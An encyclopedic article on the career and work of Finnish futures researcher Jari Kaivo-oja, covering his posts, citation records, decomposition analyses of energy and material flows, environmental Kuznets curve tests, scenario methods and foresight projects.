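# Jari Kaivo-oja: Career and Work of a Finnish Futures Researcher

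## Education, posts and institutions

Jari Kaivo-oja is a Finnish futures researcher and a research director at the Finland Futures Research Centre (FFRC), part of the Turku School of Economics at the University of Turku. He works from an office in Tampere. Since the early 1990s he has published on sustainable development, energy economics, foresight methods and innovation, and more recently on digital business and artificial intelligence. He holds the Finnish title of adjunct professor at three universities and has had professorial posts in Lithuania.

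### Futures research, foresight and the Turku centre

Futures research is the academic study of which developments could follow from present conditions, which of them look likely, and which of them people would want.

In *Towards the Dynamic Paradigm of Futures Research*, a doctoral thesis from the Turku School of Economics, Kuosa (2009) argues that futures research is not a discipline but a group of methods, interests and approaches that researchers attach to other sciences. Kuosa identifies prediction, from the oracles of antiquity to present-day astrology, as the oldest way of thinking about the future. Modern futures research came next, and Kuosa expects a further approach to grow out of chaos theory and the study of dynamic systems, but concedes that the field has not agreed on this division. If Kuosa is right that futures research is not a single discipline, people can come to it from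 many subjects. Kaivo-oja came to it from regional studies and environmental policy.

Foresight, the applied side of the field, is organised work, usually with experts or stakeholders, that examines several possible futures to inform present decisions. In *Foresight Methodologies in Field of Sustainability Analyses*, a call for papers for a journal issue they edited, Kaivo-oja and Haukioja write that foresight is meant to help decision-makers in complex situations that need strategic or visionary decisions. An example from Kaivo-oja's work is a set of 1999 reports for the Finnish National Board of Education on the skills that the food, hotel, finance and building-services industries would need before 2004.

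The Finland Futures Research Centre (FFRC) describes itself in its publication list, *Julkaisut 1992–2009* ("Publications 1992–2009"), as a separate institute of the Turku School of Economics. The titles listed range from energy taxation to telework, water services and the future tasks of the police. Much of this was project work for outside clients, and it also supported younger researchers. Kuosa, for example, had no research funding in the first years of doctoral study and earned a living from the centre's foresight projects.

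The centre's institutional home changed at some point between 2009 and 2016. The imprint of *Coolest Student Papers at Finland Futures Research Centre 2015–2016* (Höyssä, Aalto and colleagues, 2016) places the FFRC in the University of Turku, with the Turku School of Economics as its postal address and offices in Turku, Helsinki and Tampere. The title page of Ahvenharju's doctoral thesis, *Futures Consciousness as a Human Anticipatory Capacity* (2022), lists the institutions in the same order and adds "Futures Studies" as a subject. Two FFRC researchers supervised the thesis, so the centre trains researchers as well as carrying out projects.

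### Degrees

The University of Turku's staff profile, *Jari Kaivo-oja*, gives his academic degree only as "Dr". The centre's publication list gives more detail and links the degree to Tampere rather than Turku.

In 1998 he completed a licentiate thesis in the Department of Regional Studies and Environmental Policy, part of the Faculty of Economics and Administration at the University of Tampere. The licentiate is a Finnish postgraduate degree between the master's and the doctorate. The thesis is in Finnish, and its title translates roughly as "Essays on a futures-conscious regional and social policy of sustainable development". An author note in *Sustainability and Economic Growth* (Malaska, Kaivo-oja and Luukkanen, 1999) lists him as a licentiate in administrative sciences and a researcher at the FFRC.

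He received his doctorate in 2004, also from Tampere. The dissertation, *Analyses of Historical and Future Problems of Sustainable Development*, is 434 pages long. Its subtitle describes it as a collection of research articles on how to analyse, plan for and evaluate "spatial sustainability". The Finland Futures Research Centre does not name a department or degree subject in its entry for the dissertation, but the spatial and planning themes in the subtitle suggest that it continued his licentiate work.

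Neither the staff profile nor the 1999 author note gives the subject or year of his first degree, or the university that awarded it. His licentiate in administrative sciences is weak evidence for any of these details.

### Posts and titles

Kaivo-oja was publishing well before he had either postgraduate degree. In 1993 he wrote about the municipalities of the Mikkeli "eco-province", a model project for sustainable development in eastern Finland, and in 1994 he and Asko Fagerlund reported on the project's activities since 1991. The provincial government published that report, but the FFRC includes it in its own list, so the list does not reliably show when he joined the centre. By December 1995 he was at least working with the centre, as one of four authors of an interim report on energy and carbon dioxide taxes for the Ministry of the Environment and the FFRC. The 1999 author note is firmer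 evidence because it states his post.

The date of his promotion to research director is also unclear. He had the post by 2017, when the Finnish magazine Valokynä quoted him under that title in *Teollinen vallankumous poistaa raja-aitoja*. In 2021 the education organisation Opinkirjo introduced him as "dosentti, tutkimusjohtaja" (docent, research director) in its collection *Tulevaisuudet ja hedelmällinen toisin ajattelu*, to which he contributed an article on anticipating the future in education.

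Kaivo-oja is a docent, or adjunct professor, at the Faculty of Sciences of the University of Helsinki, the Faculty of Social Sciences of the University of Lapland, and the Faculty of Technology and Innovation of the University of Vaasa. The title recognises a scholar's competence in a field, and a Finnish university can grant it to someone who works elsewhere. It is not in itself a salaried chair, and the translation "adjunct professor" can wrongly suggest a part-time teaching post. His profile does not give the date or field of any of the three titles.

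In 2011 he was a visiting scholar at Stanford University in California. The University of Turku does not name his department or say how long he stayed. The FFRC lists two earlier papers of his, one written with Samppa Inkinen, for a conference on innovation journalism at Stanford in May 2009.

Kazimieras Simonavicius University in Lithuania made Kaivo-oja a research professor in December 2018. The profile gives his title there since June 2021 as "Professor Atestatas (Social sciences)"; *atestatas* is the Lithuanian word for a certificate. Outside the profile, the title slide of Kaivo-oja (2021), *Synthesis of historical evolution of development theory and evolutionary futures and anticipation*, a talk he gave on 21 June 2021, is consistent with that date. It lists "Professor" next to "Research Director" and "Adjunct Professor", but does not connect the title with a university.

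The profile lists several shorter roles without dates. He has evaluated projects for the European Union's security research programmes, served as Finnish coordinator of COST A22, a European network on foresight methods, and lectured for the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He also blogged on foresight for more than two years for Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund. The publication list supports the Sitra role, with twelve of his posts on its foresight site for 2009 alone, on subjects including patents, social media, neuroeconomics and fear in the workplace. It also confirms work for VTT, the state technical research centre, for which he edited a confidential report on personal navigation in 1999. The profile is the only source for the EU evaluation work.

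### Two versions of the profile

The University of Turku has published two biographies of Kaivo-oja, and some of their figures differ. In May 2026 both were online, the older on the Finnish-language page and the newer on the English-language page.

| | Older text | Newer text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct professorships | Helsinki, Lapland | Helsinki, Lapland, Vaasa |
| Large EU research projects | 7 | 8 |
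| EU research programmes | FP6, FP7 | FP6, FP7, Horizon 2020 |
| Posts in Lithuania | none | research professor, then professor |
| Statement about citations | none | "one of the most cited" Finnish researchers in the field |

These look like updates rather than contradictions. The latest date in the older University of Turku biography is 2011, and the latest EU programme it mentions is FP7, which ran from 2007 to 2013. It probably dates from the early 2010s and was left in place. The newer text covers his career up to 2023 and is the better source for posts and titles, but the Finnish page still doesn't mention Vaasa or Lithuania.

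The count of seven or eight large projects needs more caution, because neither biography lists them or explains what makes a project large. Both describe his role as "planning and implementing" them, which could mean anything from leading a consortium to writing one part of an application. The newer biography names one EU project in which he was principal investigator, a study of big data and regional specialisation from 2019 to 2021.

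### Co-authors

Kaivo-oja has written much of his work with others, and a few names recur over many years.

From the mid-1990s, Kaivo-oja wrote about energy taxes, the information society and the theory of sustainable growth with Pentti Malaska, whom Kuosa considers a pioneer of the field. By 1999 Malaska was a professor emeritus at the FFRC. Jyrki Luukkanen has written with Kaivo-oja about energy and emissions since 1995, including studies of Laos in 2025. In 1999 Luukkanen was a senior researcher in the Tampere department where Kaivo-oja had taken his licentiate. Jarmo Vehmas, another member of the group, was lead author of their 1999 article on Nordic environmental taxes in the journal *Energy Policy* and co-wrote the recent work on Laos.

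The other two long-term partners come from innovation and management research. Steffen Roth edited a 2009 book on non-technological innovation that included a chapter by Kaivo-oja, and published an article with him in 2017 on the division of labour in management research. Teemu Santonen worked with him in 2009 on how a national open innovation system could reward its contributors, and in 2024 on worldwide and European interest in terms such as "green transition" and "artificial intelligence".

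### How far citation counts can be trusted

In the newer biography, the University of Turku calls him one of the most cited Finnish futures researchers in international peer-reviewed journals, but gives no figures or comparison.

In April 2025, Rankless' *Jari Kaivo‐oja*, an online profile built from the open publication index OpenAlex, listed 70 papers and about 1,500 citations. In October 2025, a separate Rankless record under the same name listed 21 papers and 373 citations. This smaller record is almost certainly for the same man. Its co-authors include Luukkanen, Malaska and Vehmas, as well as Sandro Mendonça, Miguel Pina e Cunha and Frank Ruff, with whom he published a 2004 article on wild cards (unlikely events with large effects).

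Databases split authors in this way when software fails to match two sets of papers to one person. Either record alone undercounts his papers and citations. Together they list 91 papers and nearly 1,900 citations, but this total may be too high because the records were captured six months apart. If OpenAlex moved papers from one record to the other between captures, the total counts them twice.

The computer science database CSAuthors, on its page *Jari Kaivo-oja*, lists at least 22 papers from 2015 to 2024 but none of his energy and sustainability work from the 1990s and 2000s. The FFRC's own list, by contrast, includes too much. Of its 22 entries with his name for 1999, only four are articles in international journals; the rest include lectures, a book review and reports for public bodies. It also lists one 1998 article from the journal *Futures* twice, with the authors in a different order.

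None of these sources ranks him against other Finnish futures researchers, so the statement in his university profile can't be confirmed or refuted from them. A fair test would need merged author records from a single database for everyone compared, and a decision about who counts as a futures researcher. Kuosa's description of the field shows why that decision is awkward. In the larger Rankless record, 27 of the 70 papers fall under economics and econometrics, and the most frequent topics are sustainable development, environmental impact and energy. A ranking based on all his citations would therefore compare an energy and sustainability scholar with colleagues who may publish mainly on scenarios or education.

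## Statistical studies of energy, emissions and sustainability

In much of their work on sustainable development, Kaivo-oja and his co-authors use national statistics to study how energy use, emissions and material use change as an economy grows. Emissions may rise because total output is larger, because heavy industry has a bigger share of it, or because factories burn more fuel for the same output. Decomposition analysis splits the change in emissions into the parts due to each factor.

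### How decomposition analysis works

Energy economists had used the method for about two decades when Malaska, Luukkanen and Kaivo-oja (1999), in *Decomposition Method in Sustainability Analysis*, extended it to materials, labour and capital. It starts by writing a total as a product. Emissions (C), for example, equal GDP (x) multiplied by emissions per unit of GDP, or emission intensity (y). If GDP changes by Δx and intensity by Δy from their base-year values x₀ and y₀, the change in emissions is:

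ΔC = Δx·y₀ + Δy·x₀ + Δx·Δy

The term Δx·y₀ is the change growth would have caused if intensity had stayed the same. The term Δy·x₀ is the change the new intensity would have caused in an economy of the old size. The last term, Δx·Δy, exists only because both factors changed, so it does not clearly belong to either. Approximate methods drop it or leave it as an unexplained residual.

JiWu Sun and Malaska developed an exact method that leaves no residual in the mid-1990s. The Turku School of Economics published their 1995 study of China's energy efficiency and Sun's 1996 study of world energy consumption. Sun's rule, "jointly created, equally distributed", gives each factor half of the joint effect.

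Suppose that GDP rises from 100 to 120 while emissions per unit of GDP fall from 1.0 to 0.9. Emissions then rise from 100 to 108, and Sun's rule divides the increase as follows:

| | Growth in GDP | Lower intensity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect with the other factor unchanged | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| Share of the joint effect | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Contribution | +19 | −11 | +8 |

Because these are accounting results, the −11 would be the same whether a carbon tax, a new power plant or the closure of an old steelworks had lowered the intensity.

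Malaska and colleagues question the equal split, which is also a convention. They accept it when both factors change by the same percentage, but argue that when one changes more, the excess should count towards that factor alone. In their general formulas, a coefficient c, defined by Δx/x₀ = c·Δy/y₀, represents the imbalance. Factor x is assigned c/2 of the joint effect and factor y the rest, so c = 1 gives Sun's equal split.

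They derive these formulas from a diagram in which both factors rise. In the example above, the factors move in opposite directions and c is −2, so the formulas put growth at +22 and intensity at −14. The total is still +8, but the formulas attribute more to growth than the 20 units it would have added on its own, which is hard to defend. The equal split is more sensible here, and Malaska and colleagues return to it when they move on to three factors.

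The three-factor version divides the economy into industries. Each industry's energy use equals GDP times the industry's share of GDP times its energy use per unit of output. Adding up the industries gives an activity effect (the whole economy grew), a structural effect (some industries gained share from others) and an intensity effect (industries used more or less energy for the same output). The method divides each joint effect equally among the factors involved. Pollution, materials, labour or capital can replace energy in the formula.

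Luukkanen, Kaivo-oja and Vehmas (2000), in *Rakennemuutos Suomessa vuosina 1975–1996* ("Structural change in Finland 1975–1996"), applied the approach to electricity, labour and capital in branches of Finnish production. Other research groups divide the joint effect differently, so contributions from studies with different rules are not directly comparable, even where the totals agree. Hoekstra and van den Bergh used a hypothetical numerical example to compare two families of decomposition methods for physical flows.

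### Advanced Sustainability Analysis

Advanced Sustainability Analysis (ASA) is a framework from the FFRC that uses decomposition to compare economic growth with environmental stress. The 1999 report does not use the name, but it turns the effects described above into measures of sustainability:

- Dematerialisation of production is the intensity effect with its sign reversed. It is the amount of material saved because industries needed less for each unit of output.
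- Immaterialisation of consumption is the intensity and structural effects added together, again with the sign reversed.
- Rebound is the structural effect plus the activity effect.

The change in total material use is then rebound minus dematerialisation. If the figures in the worked example were tonnes of material and the structure of the economy had not changed, dematerialisation would be 11 tonnes and rebound 19 tonnes.

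Both terms have other meanings elsewhere. Hoffrén's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Eco-efficiency of Welfare Generation in a National Economy* (2001), on which Luukkanen and Kaivo-oja commented, defines dematerialisation more broadly, as an absolute or relative reduction in the materials used, or the waste generated, per unit of economic output. The more important difference concerns rebound, which economists normally define as extra consumption caused by an efficiency gain, as when people drive further because their cars use less fuel. The 1999 definition counts all growth as rebound, whatever its cause, so a large rebound figure is not evidence that efficiency gains caused the consumption that offset them.

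Malaska and colleagues also describe sustainable development as a "tunnel" between two limits. Environmental stress has to fall below an ecological threshold, but cutting it too fast may bring unemployment, slow growth or a loss of competitiveness. They propose indicators such as emissions and material use for the environmental limit, and GDP growth, capital accumulation and unemployment for the socio-economic one. A cross-section of the tunnel is a "sustainability window". According to the University of Turku's *Publications* list, Luukkanen, Vehmas and Kaivo-oja returned to the window much later in two articles in the journal *Sustainability*, one on Thailand in 2021 and one on growth and degrowth, written with Tadhg O'Mahony, in 2024.

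### Finnish material flows, 1960–1996

In *Decomposition Analysis of Finnish Material Flows* (2000), Hoffrén, Luukkanen and Kaivo-oja adapted the method from energy to materials and calculated activity, structural and intensity effects for each sector. The *Journal of Industrial Ecology* published the article and, seven years later, a one-page correction.

According to the abstract published with the correction by Hoffren, Lukkanen and Kaivo-Oja (2007), in *Decomposition analysis of Finnish material flows*, GDP per tonne of material rose by 175 percent between 1960 and 1996, so Finland needed about 64 percent less material per unit of GDP at the end of the period. Material consumption still grew substantially in electricity, gas and water supply, in pulp and paper, in civil engineering, and in mining and quarrying. Economic growth added most to material use in infrastructure and paper production.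 The abstract also lists mining and quarrying among the sectors with the least growth, perhaps because one list covers total consumption and the other only the activity effect.

A material-flow series measures weight. Finland's direct material flow, as Hoffrén describes it, adds together ores, stone, peat, wood, fossil fuels, crops, fish, berries and mushrooms. It leaves out air and water, for which there were no reliable statistics, and "hidden flows" that never enter the economy, such as rock moved in mining and branches left after logging. A tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of coal, so the total is only a rough guide to environmental damage.

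Decomposition by sector also does not identify the final buyer. An activity effect in the paper industry, for example, can show that mills used more wood as the economy grew, but not that customers abroad bought the paper. Mäenpää and Juutinen (2001), in *Materials Flows in Finland*, separated the materials needed for exports from those for domestic consumption. By 1997 exports made up about half of Finland's total material requirement, a broader measure that includes hidden flows. Exports also accounted for all of its growth over the study period, while the domestic part stayed fairly constant.

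Later official figures also show efficiency improving while totals rose. Statistics Finland (2011) reported that total material requirement almost doubled between 1970 and 2010, although material use per unit of GDP was at its lowest in 2009.

### Does material use fall as countries grow richer?

The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that environmental stress first rises with income and then, above a certain level, falls as a result of further growth. It may fall because richer people demand a cleaner environment, technology improves, and services replace heavy industry. In *Talouskasvu ja ympäristö* ("Economic growth and the environment"), an article in a Finnish economics journal, Haukioja and Kaivo-oja (1998) concluded that theory could not settle whether growth helps or harms the environment, because it allowed for both.

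Three years later they tested the hypothesis with Tomi Seppälä. In *The EKC Hypothesis Does Not Hold for Direct Material Flows*, published in *Population and Environment*, Seppälä, Haukioja and Kaivo-oja (2001) used data for the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Finland from 1975 to 1994 and found no support for the curve in aggregated direct material flows. This was one of the first such tests on material data. The result, from five rich countries over twenty years, is evidence against an automatic decline in material use, but it does not apply to single pollutants, which may behave differently.

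Kaivo-oja's own group criticized the test in *Material flows and economic growth* (Vehmas, Luukkanen and Kaivo-oja, 2003), pointing out that GDP and material-flow statistics treat trade differently and that the 2001 article had not mentioned the problem. GDP includes exports and subtracts imports. Direct material input includes imports and does not subtract exports, so a country that imports ore and exports steel has a high material input for its GDP. In analysing the 15 countries then in the European Union, the group therefore compared direct material input with GDP, and domestic material consumption (which subtracts exports) with private and public consumption. They calculated totals as well as figures per head, because stress per head can fall while the total rises with population. This made the comparison more consistent, but they did not claim to have made the two sets of accounts compatible.

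The 2003 report also extended a classification by the economist Sander de Bruyn, who had distinguished weak from strong "de-linking" of stress from growth. Vehmas, Luukkanen and Kaivo-oja added cases in which GDP falls or intensity rises:

| Type of change | GDP | Environmental stress | Stress per unit of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong de-linking | rises | falls | falls |
| Weak de-linking | rises | rises | falls |
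| Recessive de-linking | falls | falls | falls |
| Expansive re-linking | rises | rises | rises |
| Weak re-linking | falls | falls | rises |
| Strong re-linking | falls | rises | rises |

The worked example, with GDP up 20 percent and emissions up 8 percent, is weak de-linking. When Vehmas and colleagues compared material input with GDP over ten- and twenty-year periods between 1980 and 2000, they found only the three types in which GDP rises. Shorter periods would have picked up recessions. They also warn that even a clear inverted U does not show why environmental stress fell, which could be due to growth, environmental policy or something else. Vehmas, Luukkanen and Kaivo-oja published a later article on the subject, *Linking analyses and environmental Kuznets curves for aggregated material flows*, in the *Journal of Cleaner Production* in 2007.

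In 2015 Kaivo-oja and Samuli Aho still used the curve, together with time-series analysis, to forecast carbon dioxide emissions in India and China up to 2020. This does not contradict the 2001 result, since carbon dioxide is a different measure of stress, but it uses the curve for prediction, which the 2003 report had treated with caution.

### Energy and carbon dioxide in Southeast Asia

In *ASEAN tigers and sustainability of energy use*, published in *Energy Policy*, Luukkanen and Kaivo-oja (2002) applied Sun's complete decomposition to the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They compared changes in energy intensity and carbon dioxide intensity from 1971 to 1997, and divided changes in energy use and emissions into activity, structural and intensity effects. Related articles covered world regions and the G7 countries. The FFRC studied the region again in Vehmas,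 Luukkanen and colleagues (2012), *Key Trends of Climate Change in the ASEAN Countries*, using data for 1980 to 2005.

Other researchers later extended the ASEAN analysis to 2016. *Energy Related CO2 Emissions Growth in ASEAN* (2019) attributes slower emissions growth in some of the large emitters mainly to energy efficiency and, to a lesser extent, to a shift towards gas and renewables. Emissions still rose steadily in most of the countries, which is weak de-linking at best in the terms of the 2003 report.

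In the 2025 work on Laos, the group used a different form of decomposition. Vehmas, Saunders Vazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition analysis of carbon dioxide emissions from fuel combustion in Lao PDR*, start from the Kaya identity, which writes emissions as a product of four factors:

CO₂ = (CO₂ / energy) × (energy / GDP) × (GDP / population) × population

They combine it with a two-factor method. Vehmas (2009) had shown in *Decomposition analysis of CO2 emissions from fuel combustion in selected countries* how to chain such steps by splitting the total into two factors, splitting one of those into two more, and so on. This avoids dividing joint effects among four factors at once.

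The Laos study, which covers 2000 to 2022, finds that growing reliance on fossil fuels, particularly the lignite burned at the Hongsa power plant, added significantly to emissions. Hydropower still dominates electricity generation, but transport and industry depend on imported petroleum and coal. Emissions per head have risen quickly but remain below the world average.

The Kaya identity can be used to show that carbon emissions per unit of energy rose, but the authors had to know what Laos had built to link the rise to Hongsa. They also write that deforestation made matters worse by reducing the forests that absorb carbon. That conclusion must rest on other evidence, because a decomposition of emissions from fuel combustion has no term for forests.

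The same four authors presented a second paper at the conference. *Fair and sustainable energy transition in Lao PDR* (Saunders Vazquez, Luukkanen and colleagues, 2025) treats the transition as a social and political problem as well as a technical one. The University of Turku's *FAIR* project, which runs from March 2025 to December 2026, covers the same subject. It studies how energy policy can take account of marginalised groups, and its partners include the Lao Ministry of Energy and Mines.

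### Research projects and work beyond decomposition

The EU's Horizon 2020 programme funded a large set of European studies through the EUFORIE project. In 2016 Vehmas, Luukkanen, Kaivo-oja and Hanna Heino wrote a project report on what had driven energy efficiency in the 28 member states. A second, 262-page report examined synergies and trade-offs between energy efficiency and other sustainability indicators. Kaivo-oja and his colleagues had published a method for measuring such synergies in *Environmental Policy and Governance* in 2012. The method measures how far different dimensions of sustainability improve together, whereas decomposition divides up the change in a single total.

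In Finland, Kaivo-oja worked on EL-TRAN, a project on the electricity system under the Academy of Finland's Strategic Research Council. The University of Turku gives 2018–2023 as the combined dates for this project and one on manufacturing. In a 2018 article in *Energy Policy*, lead author Juha Panula-Ontto, Kaivo-oja and other co-authors examined how Finland could balance electricity supply and demand in a system with more renewable energy. They used cross-impact analysis, which works from assessments of how factors influence one another.

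In 2025 Kaivo-oja and Antti Ainamo turned from national economies to companies. Their article in *Sustainability*, "Truly Sustainable Responsibility", proposes a line of research that builds on environmental management, corporate social responsibility and corporate sustainability.

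## Scenarios, expert surveys and foresight projects

Decomposition explains past changes. To study possible future ones, Kaivo-oja has used scenarios, which are consistent descriptions of possible futures, and surveys of experts. He has applied both in European and Finnish projects, and he and his co-authors have tried to improve the methods.

### Six scenarios of social development

Kaivo-oja (1999), in *Alternative scenarios of social development*, an article in the journal *Sustainable Development*, compared six paths that a society might follow:

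- Deep Ecology
- Strong Sustainable Development
- Weak Sustainable Development
- Boomsday
- Doomsday
- the World Bank "Policy Tunnel"

He built the scenarios from theory, including the concepts of strong and weak sustainability in environmental economics. Supporters of weak sustainability accept the loss of a forest if society gains enough machinery, buildings or skills in return, while supporters of strong sustainability hold that such assets cannot replace nature. He connected Boomsday, and more loosely the Policy Tunnel, to the environmental Kuznets curve. His own 2001 test did not support the curve, which weakens the case for Boomsday as far as materials are concerned.

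Kaivo-oja judged the scenarios by environmental sustainability, economic efficiency and social equality. In most of them, a society could not meet all three criteria. He concluded that sustainable development involves real conflicts, and that global strategies based on simple, general ideas of sustainability could even harm developing societies. For example, a uniform limit on energy use might have little effect on a rich country but leave a poor one without electricity. He proposed instead to analyse a country's current situation first and then choose a strategy to fit it. His argument shows that the criteria can conflict, but not how often they do, because scenarios built from theory do not measure likelihood.

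*Social and ecological destruction in the first class*, a later article in the same journal, proposed a seventh scenario in addition to the six.

### Scenarios with more than two factors

Kaivo-oja returned to the problem of missing scenarios 25 years later as fourth author of *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024). The paper criticises the usual way of building scenarios, in which a planning team lists the factors that could shape the future, ranks them by impact and uncertainty, and keeps the top two. The team gives each factor two extreme outcomes and combines these outcomes in a two-by-two matrix to produce four scenarios. It can include a third factor only by replacing one of the first two.

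Their other objection concerns the extremes. A "true distinction" puts every possible case on exactly one of two sides. Capitalism versus socialism is not one, because a feudal society is neither. Roth and colleagues therefore replace the pair with two yes-or-no questions, whether the society is capitalist and whether it is socialist. With n such questions, there are 2ⁿ scenarios.

Their example is a matrix of digital transformation that Bodrožić and Adler published in 2022. On one axis, public policy is either laissez-faire or proactive. On the other, companies rely either on business process management or on community and collaboration. Treated as four separate questions, the same ideas give 2⁴ = 16 scenarios, of which the original matrix shows four:

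| Scenario | Laissez-faire policy | Proactive policy | Business process management | Collaborative management | In the original matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital authoritarianism | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Digital democracy | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Digital oligarchy | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Digital localism | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| All four factors | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
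| None of the four ("null scenario") | no | no | no | no | no |

The original also omits the other ten combinations. Roth and colleagues interpret the case with all four factors, which looks contradictory, as an entrepreneurial state competing with private firms in an otherwise free market, while companies combine both styles of management. The null scenario is a reminder that the chosen factors may not matter. The method would give eight combinations if applied to the three criteria of the 1999 article.

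This is a useful check for omissions, but each added factor doubles the number of scenarios. Ten factors give 1,024, and someone still has to choose which to develop. Yes-or-no answers also ignore matters of degree, whereas most economic policy lies between laissez-faire and state direction. Roth and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases that a two-by-two matrix would oversimplify. They also note that, according to other researchers, there is little evidence that scenario planning makes organisations more resilient.

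### Which factors futures researchers choose

Any scenario method depends on the factors people put into it. In *Is the future a political economy?*, Roth and Kaivo-Oja (2016) examined which parts of society receive the most attention in three leading journals: *Futures*, *Long Range Planning* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

They divided modern society into ten areas and chose search words for each from the most frequent words in a large collection of English-language books published between 1800 and 2000. Nine areas had five words each, and sport had one. The words for politics, for example, were "states", "war", "government", "political" and "force". They then counted the words in the full text of each journal from its first issue to March 2015. The table shows each area's share of the total, except sport, which made up less than 1 percent in both the journals and the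 books.

| Area | Three journals (%) | Books (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Politics | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| Science | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Mass media | 13.4 | 7.9 |
| Education | 12.4 | 10.1 |
| Art | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Health | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Law | 5.3 | 15.7 |
| Religion | 1.7 | 13.4 |

Politics, the economy and science together account for 53 percent of the references in the journals and 40 percent in the books. Roth and Kaivo-Oja conclude that the field mainly imagines futures as political economies and suggest that solutions to political and economic problems may lie in the areas it neglects.

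The comparison with books supports only part of this conclusion. The economy is clearly over-represented in the journals, but politics has a slightly smaller share than in books. Politics looks over-represented only if every area should receive equal attention. The result also depends on which words are counted for each area. "Design" counts as art, and "method" and "theory" count as science, although an article on forecasting engine sales might use all three. The gap for religion is harder to explain away, even allowing for the many religious books of the nineteenth century. A planning team that took its factors from these journals would rarely consider faith.

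### The knowledge society handbook and other projects

Around 2000, the European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions (Eurofound), an EU agency, began work on foresight for the "knowledge society". The term covers related trends such as the spread of information technology, the growth of services and the importance of innovation. The FFRC and PREST, a research institute at the University of Manchester, prepared a practical guide for managers, policymakers, trade unionists and voluntary organisations.

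Eurofound's *Handbook of Knowledge Society Foresight* (2003) consists mostly of questions and answers about topics such as who will pay for an exercise, how far ahead it should look and how to find suitable experts. Kaivo-oja wrote it with Michael Keenan and Ian Miles. His later articles also list Denis Loveridge as an author of the handbook, but the handbook itself acknowledges him as a contributor.

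An annex on the foundations of foresight research covers what such research can establish. Nobody can observe the future, so there are no facts about it. Researchers can only assess how feasible, probable, desirable and important an event seems, and their assessment may influence the decisions that bring it about. More information doesn't always reduce uncertainty, because it can reveal unnoticed complications. The annex turns these assessments into simple maps. For instance, an event that is probable and important is a key strategy question, while an important but improbable one calls for a detailed wild card analysis. The annex relies heavily on the Finnish scholars Ilkka Niiniluoto and Osmo Kuusi, which suggests that the team's Finnish members wrote it.

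The handbook also describes an evaluation of a Dutch foresight programme on the future of agribusiness, in which evaluators interviewed 35 people. About 70 percent thought the programme had contributed to shared ideas about innovation, and reported wider networks. Others were sceptical and would have preferred concrete recommendations for particular organisations. The interviews are evidence that foresight can bring people together, but not that the programme anticipated anything correctly.

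Eurofound tried out the methods in EUFORIA, a set of pilot exercises in Germany, Greece and Finland in 2002–03. (EUFORIE, the later energy project, is unrelated.) Eurofound (2004) describes EUFORIA as a study of how far foresight methods could help explain the knowledge society. Kaivo-oja's clearest contribution was the handbook. He is not credited on the project's five-author synthesis report, *European Knowledge Society Foresight* (Miles, Keenan and colleagues, 2004).

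His other projects in this period included the COST A22 network and FINSKEN, which produced scenarios of environmental and social change in Finland. For FINSKEN, he worked with Luukkanen and Markku Wilenius to adapt the global emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to Finnish conditions up to 2100. In 2002 he published an article with Jouni Marttinen and Jukka Varelius on Finland's regional foresight system.

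### Wild cards and weak signals

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may become important. It can point towards a wild card, an unlikely event with large effects.

In their 2004 article in *Futures*, Mendonça, Cunha, Kaivo-oja and Ruff proposed two ways for organisations to prepare for surprises. They can look for weak signals of the surprises that give some warning. For the rest, they need to be able to improvise a response during the crisis with the people and resources at hand. The same four published an article on wild cards in the civil aircraft and asset-management industries in 2009. Roth and colleagues cite that article as one of the occasional examples of scenario work that uses three dimensions instead of two.

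Wild cards can be difficult to tell apart from gradual changes. Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, examined examples from the literature and found that many were gradual changes. People are surprised by such changes because they fail to pay attention, so better monitoring would help more than improvisation.

Kaivo-oja later treated weak signals as a problem of managing knowledge inside an organisation. A salesperson may notice a change in what customers ask for, but the observation has no effect unless it reaches someone who can interpret it and act. *Weak Signals Analysis, Knowledge Management Theory and Systemic Socio-cultural Transitions* (Kaivo-oja, 2012) brings together five frameworks relevant to this process. They include a model of how organisations scan their surroundings, Nonaka's theory of how they create knowledge, and Vejlgaard's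 model of how trends spread through a population. The article is theoretical, so it does not show whether an organisation using the frameworks would notice more signals or only collect more false alarms.

The same concern appears in a blog essay of February 2026. Kaivo-oja (2026), in *The Analysis of the Future Shock for Finland and the European Union*, describes future shock as a condition affecting a whole system and proposes early warning systems to anticipate and manage it. He organises the analysis with a checklist called PESTEV + C. The first six letters are those of STEEPV, the checklist in the 2003 handbook, in a different order: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and value-related factors. A checklist of this kind makes it less likely that a team will overlook a whole area, but it cannot tell the team which warning to believe. For that, someone would have to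 keep a record of the warnings and count how many proved right. (Kaivo-oja's searches for weak signals in business data by computer belong to his work on digital business.)

### The iKnow survey in Finland

The European Commission funded the iKnow project, led by Rafael Popper of the University of Manchester, to find wild cards and weak signals that might affect science, technology and innovation policy. The FFRC's task was to develop the template for the national surveys. *iKnow ERA Toolkit* (iKnow Project, 2011) lists Kaivo-oja in its team. He and three colleagues reported the Finnish results in *iKnow Delphi 2.0 / National Survey* (Myllylä, Sajeva and colleagues, 2011).

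The Finnish team chose energy as one theme and food, agriculture, fisheries and biotechnology as the other. Each theme had five wild cards and five weak signals. In one wild card, households become self-sufficient in energy and the national grid disappears. In another, a disease destroys the algae that the world has come to depend on for fuel. Experts rated each wild card's importance for policy, its likelihood over different periods and how well prepared decision-makers were for it. They also answered questions about the interpretation, importance and implications of the weak signals.

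The team received 51 responses on wild cards and 38 on weak signals. It reports these as 89 respondents, so it may have counted some people twice. Academics made up 48 percent of the total. The private sector made up only 11 percent, compared with 27 percent across the project's five countries.

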